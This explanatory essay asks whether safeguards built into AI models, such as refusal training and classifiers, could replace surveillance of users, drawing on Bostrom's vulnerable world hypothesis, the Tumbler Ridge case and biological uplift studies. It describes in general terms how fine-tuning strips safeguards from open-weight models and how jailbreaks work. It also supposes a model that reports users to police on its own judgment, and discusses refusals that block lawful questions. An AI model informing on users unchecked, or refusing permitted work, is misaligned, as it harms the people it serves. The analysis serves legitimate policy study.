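# Whether safeguards built into AI models can replace surveillance of users

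## The problem and the proposed answer

Safeguards in artificial intelligence (AI) models and surveillance of their users are two ways to keep people from using AI to cause mass harm. A safeguard is any measure in or around a model that stops it from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a filter on its answers. Surveillance means collecting or keeping information about identifiable people's use of AI so that someone can act on it.

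Safeguards built into AI models could burden fewer people than surveillance of users does, because a refusal affects only the request that triggers it. Surveillance affects everyone who uses a system, though nearly all of them mean no harm, and the records can later be used for other purposes. If every capable model reliably refused dangerous requests, watching the people who make them might become unnecessary. The worry behind both measures is older than today's AI models, and its best-known statement hardly concerns AI.

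### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

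Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the banned physicists to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Confiscating glass and batteries would have left plenty of both in circulation. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, several cities would have been lost, and governments would then have turned to paid informants,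 police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

It is hard to say how lucky we are that nuclear weapons are so expensive. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The expense must therefore come from something other than the energy, and nobody before the 1930s could have known that this obstacle would exist.

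The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

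- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
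- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if society stays as loosely governed as it is now. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

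Some of Bostrom's black balls have little to do with individuals, such as a technology that rewards the state that strikes first, or an experiment that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. The kind most relevant to the misuse of AI is Type-1, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. The harder the destruction is to carry out, the more damage each act must do to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device with a year's work, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same work produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

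### The case for preventive policing

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Censorship works only for a while, because other people rediscover what the censor has hidden. Controlling materials works for rare ones such as plutonium but not for common ones such as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

Bostrom thinks that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would require one attacker or thousands. If every tenfold step in that number is about equally likely, halving the supply of attackers helps only when the number required is between half the old supply and all of it. Over a range of four tenfold steps, the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

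He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. The remaining option is to stop them before they act, which requires a state to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and, if something looks suspicious, pass the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer through the device or send a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom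 supposes that falling prices could bring the cost down to around US$140 per person per year. At that price, he estimates, monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings from reducing ordinary crime might exceed the cost.

A surveillance system of this kind would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

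Bostrom does not recommend the tag. He gave it an Orwellian name on purpose, and he does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh dangers such as entrenching despotic regimes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an early discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader took the tag for an extreme hypothetical and still suggested that Bostrom reconsider the passage before publication. Bostrom claims only that very effective preventive policing may be necessary if a Type-1 black ball appears and no milder measure stops it.

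### Offense dominance and small leads

Whether anything short of surveillance can stop people from misusing AI depends partly on whether the world is offense-dominant, meaning that causing a given harm is much easier than preventing it or limiting the damage. In such a world, attackers succeed even when defenders have equally good technology. This would happen, for example, if a pathogen spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine.

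The other condition is a small lead. A developer's lead is the time before others can obtain or build a model with the same dangerous capability. It is small if it is short compared with the time society needs to prepare by building defenses or reaching agreements.

Either condition alone leaves some room to respond. If defense has the advantage, defenders can keep up even as dangerous capabilities spread, because they can use the same tools and are far more numerous and better funded than the apocalyptic residual. If offense has the advantage but the lead is long, the leading developer can hold the capability back while others stockpile vaccines or negotiate treaties. Bostrom notes that an actor with an overwhelming advantage could impose a solution on everyone else, which would already amount to a form of global governance.

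When both conditions hold, the capability reaches many people before the defenses are ready, and the defenses would be inadequate even then. Only people's use of the capability is left to control, so surveillance starts to look necessary. A small lead also makes the leader less cautious. Bostrom describes a developer in a race who must either launch an AI system before it is safe or give way to a rival willing to take greater risks.

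*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect leads to run out. It argues that as algorithms become more efficient, training a model with weapons capabilities will cost less, until many groups can afford it. The essay calls this "Proliferation by Default" and compares it to cryptography, which governments once controlled for strategic reasons but which spread once computing power became cheap. The essay does not predict when this will happen, so the length of the lag has to be measured.

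Offense dominance is less settled. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control a system rather than being intrinsic to the technology, so the same system may favor attackers in one area of use and defenders in another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes that the only remedy for a vulnerable world is a dominant power that watches everybody. He argues that this remedy is unworkable in a world of rival powers and that a powerful AI could subvert it, so more of the effort should go into making the world less vulnerable. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this passage in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replies that it might be the only item on Buterin's list he disagrees with.

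### Having the AI refuse

The rival proposal starts from a difference between AI and the ingredients of "easy nukes", such as glass. Glass works the same way for everybody, but if an attacker has to ask an AI model for a weapon design, the model can decline.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task, to design a highly lethal and contagious virus and help release it. The cult he has in mind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that made and used the nerve agent sarin in the 1990s. He expects a sceptic to reply first that developers will train their systems to refuse such requests, and he grants that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have done so with some success. The proposal for universal safeguards extends this approach to every model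 capable of helping to cause a catastrophe, whoever made it.

Built-in safeguards have advantages besides privacy. A refusal takes effect before the attacker has the information, so nobody has to detect a plot in progress. Safeguards also ease Bostrom's problem of timing, because those already in place require no emergency program when someone discovers a new danger, provided that the model recognizes it. Whether safeguards can provide these advantages depends on how developers make and distribute models.

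Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model picks up chemistry and biology along with everything else, and after this stage it has no settled tendency to withhold anything. The developer then trains it on example requests paired with suitable answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Next, human raters or another AI model score its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely. The model learns to decline requests that resemble the ones it was trained to decline, including many that were not in its training examples. Refusal training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the model and mainly changes when the model reveals it, which is why users look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail.

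Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry, not in a separate component that a developer could add and inspect. Because the weights are data, anyone with access to them can copy them, run the model on suitable hardware, and change it through further training, known as fine-tuning. Changing the weights so that the safeguards weaken or disappear is called tampering.

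With a closed model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and users send it their requests. The provider can add a classifier, a separate system that scans inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones, and can fix a weakness for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. People can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot see how they use it, add safeguards to their copies or take those copies back. Closed models therefore make it easiest to maintain safeguards, but also to watch users. Users have the most privacy with open-weight models, where safeguards are least protected.

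Nielsen thinks these facts defeat the proposal. National militaries and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept models that hide truths from them, so developers will draw the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. Other people can use the techniques behind safe models to make less safe ones. As of April 2025, he notes, DeepSeek's model appeared to have few or no guardrails against biological misuse. Even where a developer does install safeguards, removing them is probably easy. He thinks the underlying problem is that an unrestricted system will always be easier to build, because understanding reality is a clear and simple goal, while deciding what to withhold is complicated and open to dispute.

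Unrestricted systems are easier to build than restricted ones, but they may still be too hard for a small group of attackers to build, and such a group may not get hold of one before defenses exist. Nielsen also assumes that superintelligence has already arrived, and a less capable model might leave the attacker with plenty of difficult work. Still, his objections show that the proposal depends on many assumptions.

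### The replacement argument

Written out in full, the argument that safeguards can replace surveillance of users has seven premises.

1. **The attacker needs help from capable AI.** Without it, the attack fails or is too difficult for the people who would want to carry it out.
2. **Safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them.** It is not enough that a model refuses a plain request. It has to go on refusing a skilled person who rewords the request for weeks.
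3. **A request can be judged without knowing who makes it.** The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from a terrorist, and the right answer has to be the same for both.
4. **A request can be judged without looking at other requests.** An attacker must gain nothing by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces.
5. **Safeguards cannot be removed.** People who hold a model's weights must be unable to strip its safeguards at a cost they can afford.
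6. **Every capable model within reach carries safeguards.** This includes models from developers who see no need for them.
7. **Keeping it so needs no oversight as intrusive as the surveillance replaced.** Somebody has to make sure that the other conditions continue to hold, and doing so must not require watching everyone who owns a powerful computer.

The proposal fails in different ways depending on which premise is false. If attackers can manage without AI, no safeguard in a model will stop them. If safeguards fail under pressure, if owners of the weights can remove them, or if one capable model has none, the attacker gets help from AI and nobody is watching. If judging a request requires knowing about the person or their earlier requests, the safeguard may still work, but only by collecting the information that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Intrusive enforcement also leads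 to surveillance, but of the people who build or run AI instead of its users.

Attackers can also choose among models, so averages are misleading. Coverage is the share of sufficiently capable models within an attacker's reach that have working safeguards. If nineteen out of twenty such models refuse, coverage is 95 per cent, but an attacker who knows about the twentieth is barely hindered.

Surveillance has the same problem with gaps in coverage. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery to control its citizens or an equally reliable substitute. Neither safeguards nor surveillance can work worldwide without cooperation that does not currently exist. A country without safeguards therefore weakens the case for replacing surveillance only to the extent that surveillance would have covered that country better.

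### Full and partial replacement

Full replacement is the claim that universal safeguards would make it unnecessary to surveil users to prevent mass harm done with AI. It requires all seven premises to hold to a very high standard, because a single success by one group may be enough to cause such harm. If someone strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model and runs it at home, those safeguards can't stop them, but a freedom tag would in principle catch them because it monitors whatever is on the screen.

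The weaker claim is that safeguards reduce how much surveillance is needed. This can be true even if several of the premises are false. Suppose models can screen most requests by content alone, and only a small class of advanced biological work requires knowing who is asking. A provider could then check the identities of a few thousand laboratory staff and leave everyone else alone. Or suppose safeguards hold for two years, until others can build comparable models without them. That might be enough time to introduce controls on physical materials, which would reduce the need for surveillance afterwards.

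Bostrom himself considers such middle positions. He suggests starting with targeted measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter checks on customers in the biotechnology supply trade, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He also describes a limited version of the freedom tag, worn only by people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern." He warns that targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may not last, and the same warning applies to safeguards in AI models.

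The value of a partial safeguard depends on the kind of attack. If each attacker does separate and limited damage, a safeguard that stops half of them prevents about half of the harm. But it changes almost nothing if thousands would try to devastate civilization and any one of them could succeed. Bostrom's estimate for halving the apocalyptic residual applies here, because stopping half of the would-be attackers halves their effective number. If nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe, the chance of one falls by perhaps a tenth or less. Safeguards would have to stop nearly everyone to reduce it much further.

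## How a safeguard differs from surveillance

A provider can stop a dangerous request without learning anything about the person who made it, or it can watch that person for months and then close their account. Both measures are safeguards, but watching the person is also surveillance. Four questions help to tell where a given measure stands:

- What does the system examine: one request, a whole conversation, or months of use across several accounts?
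- What does the provider keep afterwards: nothing, a count of blocked requests, or the full text?
- Can anyone tie the information to a person, for example through a name, a payment card or an account?
- Who can act on it: nobody, the provider's staff, or the police?

A measure is surveillance when it gives information tied to a person to somebody who can act on it, either immediately or later from a record. An officer who watches a live feed is conducting surveillance even if they write nothing down. Scanning a million conversations is not surveillance if the system passes nothing on, but the more it scans, the more would be exposed if someone began to keep the results.

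Removing names from a record may not make it anonymous. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify people from unstructured data on a large scale. Chatbot conversations are likely to contain plenty of identifying detail. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), expects them to be among the most personally sensitive records people will ever have.

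Who holds the information also matters. Barak, who stresses that he is not writing on behalf of OpenAI, thinks it is more important to restrict a government's surveillance of its own residents than surveillance by companies, because governments have unique power over their residents. He is still concerned about companies' records, partly because governments sometimes buy commercial data they could not easily collect themselves.

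### From refusal to state access

The table lists eight measures in rough order, starting with those that give other people the least information about a user and the least power over them.

| Measure | What the system examines | What someone keeps | Link to a person | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The current conversation | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| Single-request classifier | One exchange | Nothing | None | Nobody |
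| Logged blocks | One exchange at a time | A record of each block, perhaps with the text | Usually an account | The provider |
| Cross-request monitoring | Many exchanges, over time or across accounts | Histories of use | An account or group of accounts | The provider, by closing accounts |
| Identity check | Documents, not conversations | Proof of identity, or only the result | A named person | The provider |
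| Human review | Conversations that a system has flagged | Notes and a decision | An account, often a named person | Staff, who can ban or report the user |
| Report to the police | What the provider selects | A police file | A named person, if the provider or police can identify one | The police |
| State access to logs | Whatever the provider has stored | Whatever officials copy | Anyone officials choose | The state |

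The order is only rough. An identity check ties a person to an account more firmly than cross-request monitoring does, but it doesn't require the provider to read anything the person writes.

Surveillance begins when a provider logs blocked requests in a way that identifies the account. If the provider only counted them, it could learn how often people ask about nerve agents without identifying any of those people. More intrusive measures usually depend on milder ones. A reviewer needs a stored conversation to read, and the police need a name or an address. The provider's choice of what to log therefore limits what others can do with the information later.

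A provider that reports someone to the police chooses what to hand over, but when the state has access, officials make that choice. Canada's Bill C-22 would require electronic service providers to maintain the technical means for the police and the intelligence service to obtain communications, and to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to six months. Senators added some privacy protections in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards*. If such a law covered AI services, a provider's reluctance to report users would no longer be enough to protect them.

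The human labor that surveillance required used to protect people from it. Barak notes that East Germany used 1 per cent of its population as informants, on top of its full-time secret police. AI can now do much of the reading, so people can no longer assume that nobody will have time to read their stored conversations.

### Hard cases

A model that refuses a request and keeps no record of it is the clearest example of a safeguard without surveillance. But whether a record is kept depends on the service around the model. Talking to a model does not change its weights, but many chatbots save conversations, including any refusals, so that users can return to them. The refusal creates no additional record, but staff or a court may still be able to access the saved conversation.

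A filter that scans every message and keeps nothing is not surveillance under this definition either, though many users would feel watched. They would have some reason to, because they cannot see what happens on a provider's computers, and a small change in the software would make the filter record messages. Bostrom's concern about surveillance systems that a state builds and leaves unused applies here on a smaller scale. Users have only the provider's promise that nothing is kept, unless a law or an outside inspector backs it up.

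An identity check without any reading of content is a limited form of surveillance, because it shows who uses a system but not what for. It becomes much more intrusive if the provider also stores conversations, because each one is then linked to a name. Altman calls asking for ID a "privacy compromise" for adults, but thinks it is worthwhile. Deleting the documents after the check reduces the risk. A Canadian bill discussed below would require this for age checks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

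A model that reports its user is harder to classify if the only test is whether the measure is built in. Suppose a developer trained a model with email access to write to the police whenever it judged a user to be dangerous. This tendency would be in the weights, just like a tendency to refuse, but the model would be informing on the user. It belongs with reports to the police under the four questions. It could be worse than a report from a company, since nobody would check the model's judgment before the message was sent.

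OpenAI's stated policy leaves the decision to people. Altman writes that automated systems will monitor for serious misuse, and that critical risks such as threats to someone's life may go to human reviewers. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it cannot reach the parents and harm is imminent. He presents these as exceptions to a general rule that would give conversations with AI protection similar to that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

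Apple's experience shows that running a check on the user's own device does not settle whether it is surveillance, even though the provider need not receive anything. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse. According to Techdirt's *Client-Side Scanning Is An Insecure Nightmare*, the phones would have used hashes, short codes computed from files, to recognize listed images without a person looking at them. Apple postponed the plan after widespread protests and later abandoned it.

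Apple's scan was meant to find people who had such images, so the result of a match had to leave the phone. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021), the security researcher Ross Anderson called this mass surveillance through software in people's devices, as opposed to the existing monitoring of their communications. A phone that accepts a list of forbidden images from outside will also accept a longer one, and Anderson pointed out that the uses under discussion were already growing. Apple and the FBI had spoken of still images, while the European Union had been discussing videos and text as well.

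An AI safeguard on a phone could block a dangerous answer without sending anything to anyone. It would not be surveillance, even though it would examine everything the user asked. Researchers could monitor the phone's network traffic to see whether the safeguard was sending reports, which they cannot do with a filter on a company's servers. However, a later update could add reporting.

The law can also require a provider to report what it blocks. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, another law firm's summary of the Canadian bill, says that operators would not have to search their services for harmful content, but regulations might require technology to stop people uploading child abuse images. Stopping an upload does not in itself involve reporting anybody. But a separate Canadian act already requires internet services to report such material, so a provider that learns about an image it has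 blocked may have to report it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The step from blocking to reporting became a political issue in Canada after a mass shooting in February 2026. An 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and a sibling at home, then an educator and five students, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

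OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canadian ministers dated 26 February. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

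CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that the company also said it tries not to refer people to the police too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT despite the ban, through a second account that the company's system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI gave the account to the police.

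According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals some months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company may treat the danger as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

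The government responded with Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* quotes the responsible minister, Marc Miller, as saying that OpenAI had made "an egregious human error". However, the bill contains no express duty to report threats of violence. The bill, titled the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available to talk.

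The operator would also have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how often it had done so. DLA Piper interprets this as requiring disclosure rather than action. But the bill lets the government add further measures for such emergencies by regulation, which might include reporting.

None of this is law yet. A House of Commons committee was still holding hearings at the start of December 2026, according to Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Officials told reporters in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, which would put the regulator in place in late 2028. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police.

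A report may not have changed much. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, the police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, which were later returned. The cybersecurity expert David Bruno, who supports the bill, warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack. Still, unlike a ban, a report could have given the police a reason to look again.

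The case also shows why providers are likely to report more over time. The public finds out when a company failed to report someone who went on to commit a massacre, but usually only the police and the person reported know about a report on someone harmless. The company therefore hears far more about its failures to report than about its mistaken reports.

### What a mistake costs

If a model wrongly refuses a request, the user loses an answer. They can rephrase the question, look in a book or ask somebody else, and nobody need know that they asked the model. A wrongful report exposes a private conversation to strangers, which cannot be undone, and may lead to a search, a detention or an entry in a police file. The person may never find out why.

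This difference justifies different standards of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, *B* the harm that acting against a dangerous user prevents, and *C* the harm that acting against an innocent one causes. Acting prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If a wrongful block does a thousandth of the harm that a correct one prevents, the provider should block whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent. If a wrongful report does a tenth of the harm that a correct one prevents, the provider should report only when *p* is above about 9 per cent.

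Very few flagged users are likely to be dangerous, because dangerous users are so rare. OpenAI says it serves hundreds of millions of people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack, and its detector catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 10,000. It will flag 450 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people, so a flagged user has a less than 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. With the ratios above, that chance is high enough to justify blocking the request but far too low to justify calling the police. Bruno similarly says that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

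The calculation does not always favor blocking, because *B* is larger for some reports than for any block. A block only withholds one model's help, while the police may be able to stop an attacker who, like the one at Tumbler Ridge, has other tools. Where thousands of lives are at stake, even a fairly weak suspicion might justify a report. Human review can raise the probability before anyone calls the police, but only if reviewers read the conversations of many innocent people.

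Surveillance also does harm when nobody makes a mistake. People who expect a machine to pass on what they say may avoid asking about an illness, an addiction or a violent thought that frightens them. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told reporters after the shooting that AI companies should not become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". A refusal discourages only the questions it covers, as long as users believe nobody is recording them.

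### Refusal as a form of control

Refusals can also restrict people's freedom, even when nobody is watching. Most laws threaten punishment but leave people able to disobey, whether out of conscience or because they think the law does not apply to their case. A car that will not start when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath removes that choice. Universal safeguards would do the same for some kinds of knowledge, and companies that nobody elected would mostly decide which kinds. A user with a good reason for asking would have no one to explain it to.

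The companies may also refuse too much. According to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee studying Bill C-34 that platforms trying to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful expression. The association was talking about social media, but a chatbot's operator would have the same motive, and when a chatbot refuses to answer, there is no deleted post to point to.

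The bill treats the two differently. If a social media operator removes a post as child abuse material or an intimate image shared without consent, the user can contest the decision and ask for a new one. The chatbot provisions contain no such appeal against a refusal, but they do require a contact person who hears concerns about the operator's safety measures and can direct users to a complaints process or the regulator.

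Defenders of refusal can reply that it restricts what one tool will do without restricting the person. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a poison limits the customer's options but does not follow the customer home. A refusal that depends only on the request is also easier to challenge in public than a secret watchlist. Anyone can put the same question to the model, publish the result and argue that the rule is wrong, whereas people on a watchlist often do not know they are on it. Nobody has to hand over their own conversations to make this kind of challenge, as they usually would in an individual appeal, where somebody has to look at the request and perhaps at the person who made it.

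This reply is convincing while users can go elsewhere, but universal safeguards are meant to stop them from getting the same help from another capable model. If the forbidden area is small, such as making weapons that could kill thousands, few people lose anything they have a right to. If it grows to include ordinary medicine, security research or political argument, every model will refuse, and the lack of surveillance will do little for people who needed an answer. The case for refusal over surveillance therefore requires narrow, published rules that outsiders can test and change, as well as models that do not retain users' conversations.

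## Whether refusing AI help would stop an attack

A refusal prevents an attack only if the attacker needed the help. Some attackers may depend on AI completely, others may do better with it, and others may have no use for it. Even a safeguard that never failed and was built into every capable model would stop only the first group, while hindering the second and leaving the third unaffected.

If an attack requires AI help, a perfect safeguard stops it. Nielsen's doomsday cult would need AI help if none of its members knew any virology and no book or website could make up for that.

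Making an AI model refuse to help does not stop an attack that can go ahead without AI. The anthrax letters of 2001 were sent without a chatbot's help. They infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

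Most of the dispute is about attacks that AI makes more likely or worse. AI could increase the number of people who try, the chance that each succeeds, or the damage each successful attack does, and the expected harm is these three numbers multiplied together. If AI multiplies the expected harm by *R*, a perfect safeguard prevents 1 − 1/*R* of the resulting total. Raising the chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent gives an *R* of 1.5, so the safeguard would prevent a third of the harm. If AI increased all three numbers by 50 per cent, *R* would be about 3.4 and the safeguard would prevent about 70 per cent.

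It can be hard to tell whether AI help made a difference in a real case. In 2025 Indian police investigated a doctor and several others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find out how to make the poison ricin. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of *Guardian* reporting, it is unclear whether the answers contributed to the alleged plot.

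### Experiments on biological uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a given model than with the other tools available. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people given an AI model with people given only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early attempts. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a slight, statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4. The research organization RAND had teams write attack plans with and without AI and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. Neither exercise required laboratory work.

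In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them any biology. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the difference between the groups' results shows roughly how much help a perfect safeguard would remove.

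Together, the tasks modeled the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions. Experts and forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

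Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. It did seem to help people get further, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

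If the same multiple applied to whole attacks, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 30 per cent of successful attacks, or about 62 per cent at the top of the interval. But under the assumptions Bostrom used to estimate the effect of halving the apocalyptic residual, preventing 30 per cent of successful attacks would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about 4 per cent.

AI help could matter more or less in a real attack than it did in the trial. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. On the other hand, the researchers recruited and paid them, so the trial could not measure whether AI leads more people to try.

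A narrow safeguard would also block only some of the AI help that the internet-only group went without. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. Biology students learn this skill every year, and few people would want a model to refuse to teach it.

### What the trial leaves open about 2026 models

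Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), gives a more specific reason. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for assembling DNA but only 12 went on to succeed, so clumsiness in the laboratory looked like the main obstacle.

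The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The twelve successes are 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 per cent may overstate how well novices in general would do with the right materials and method, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was a weakness in the models, and that weakness has since become smaller.

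Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, better advice could make a big difference even for people who have never worked in a laboratory.

Uplift is already much larger on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

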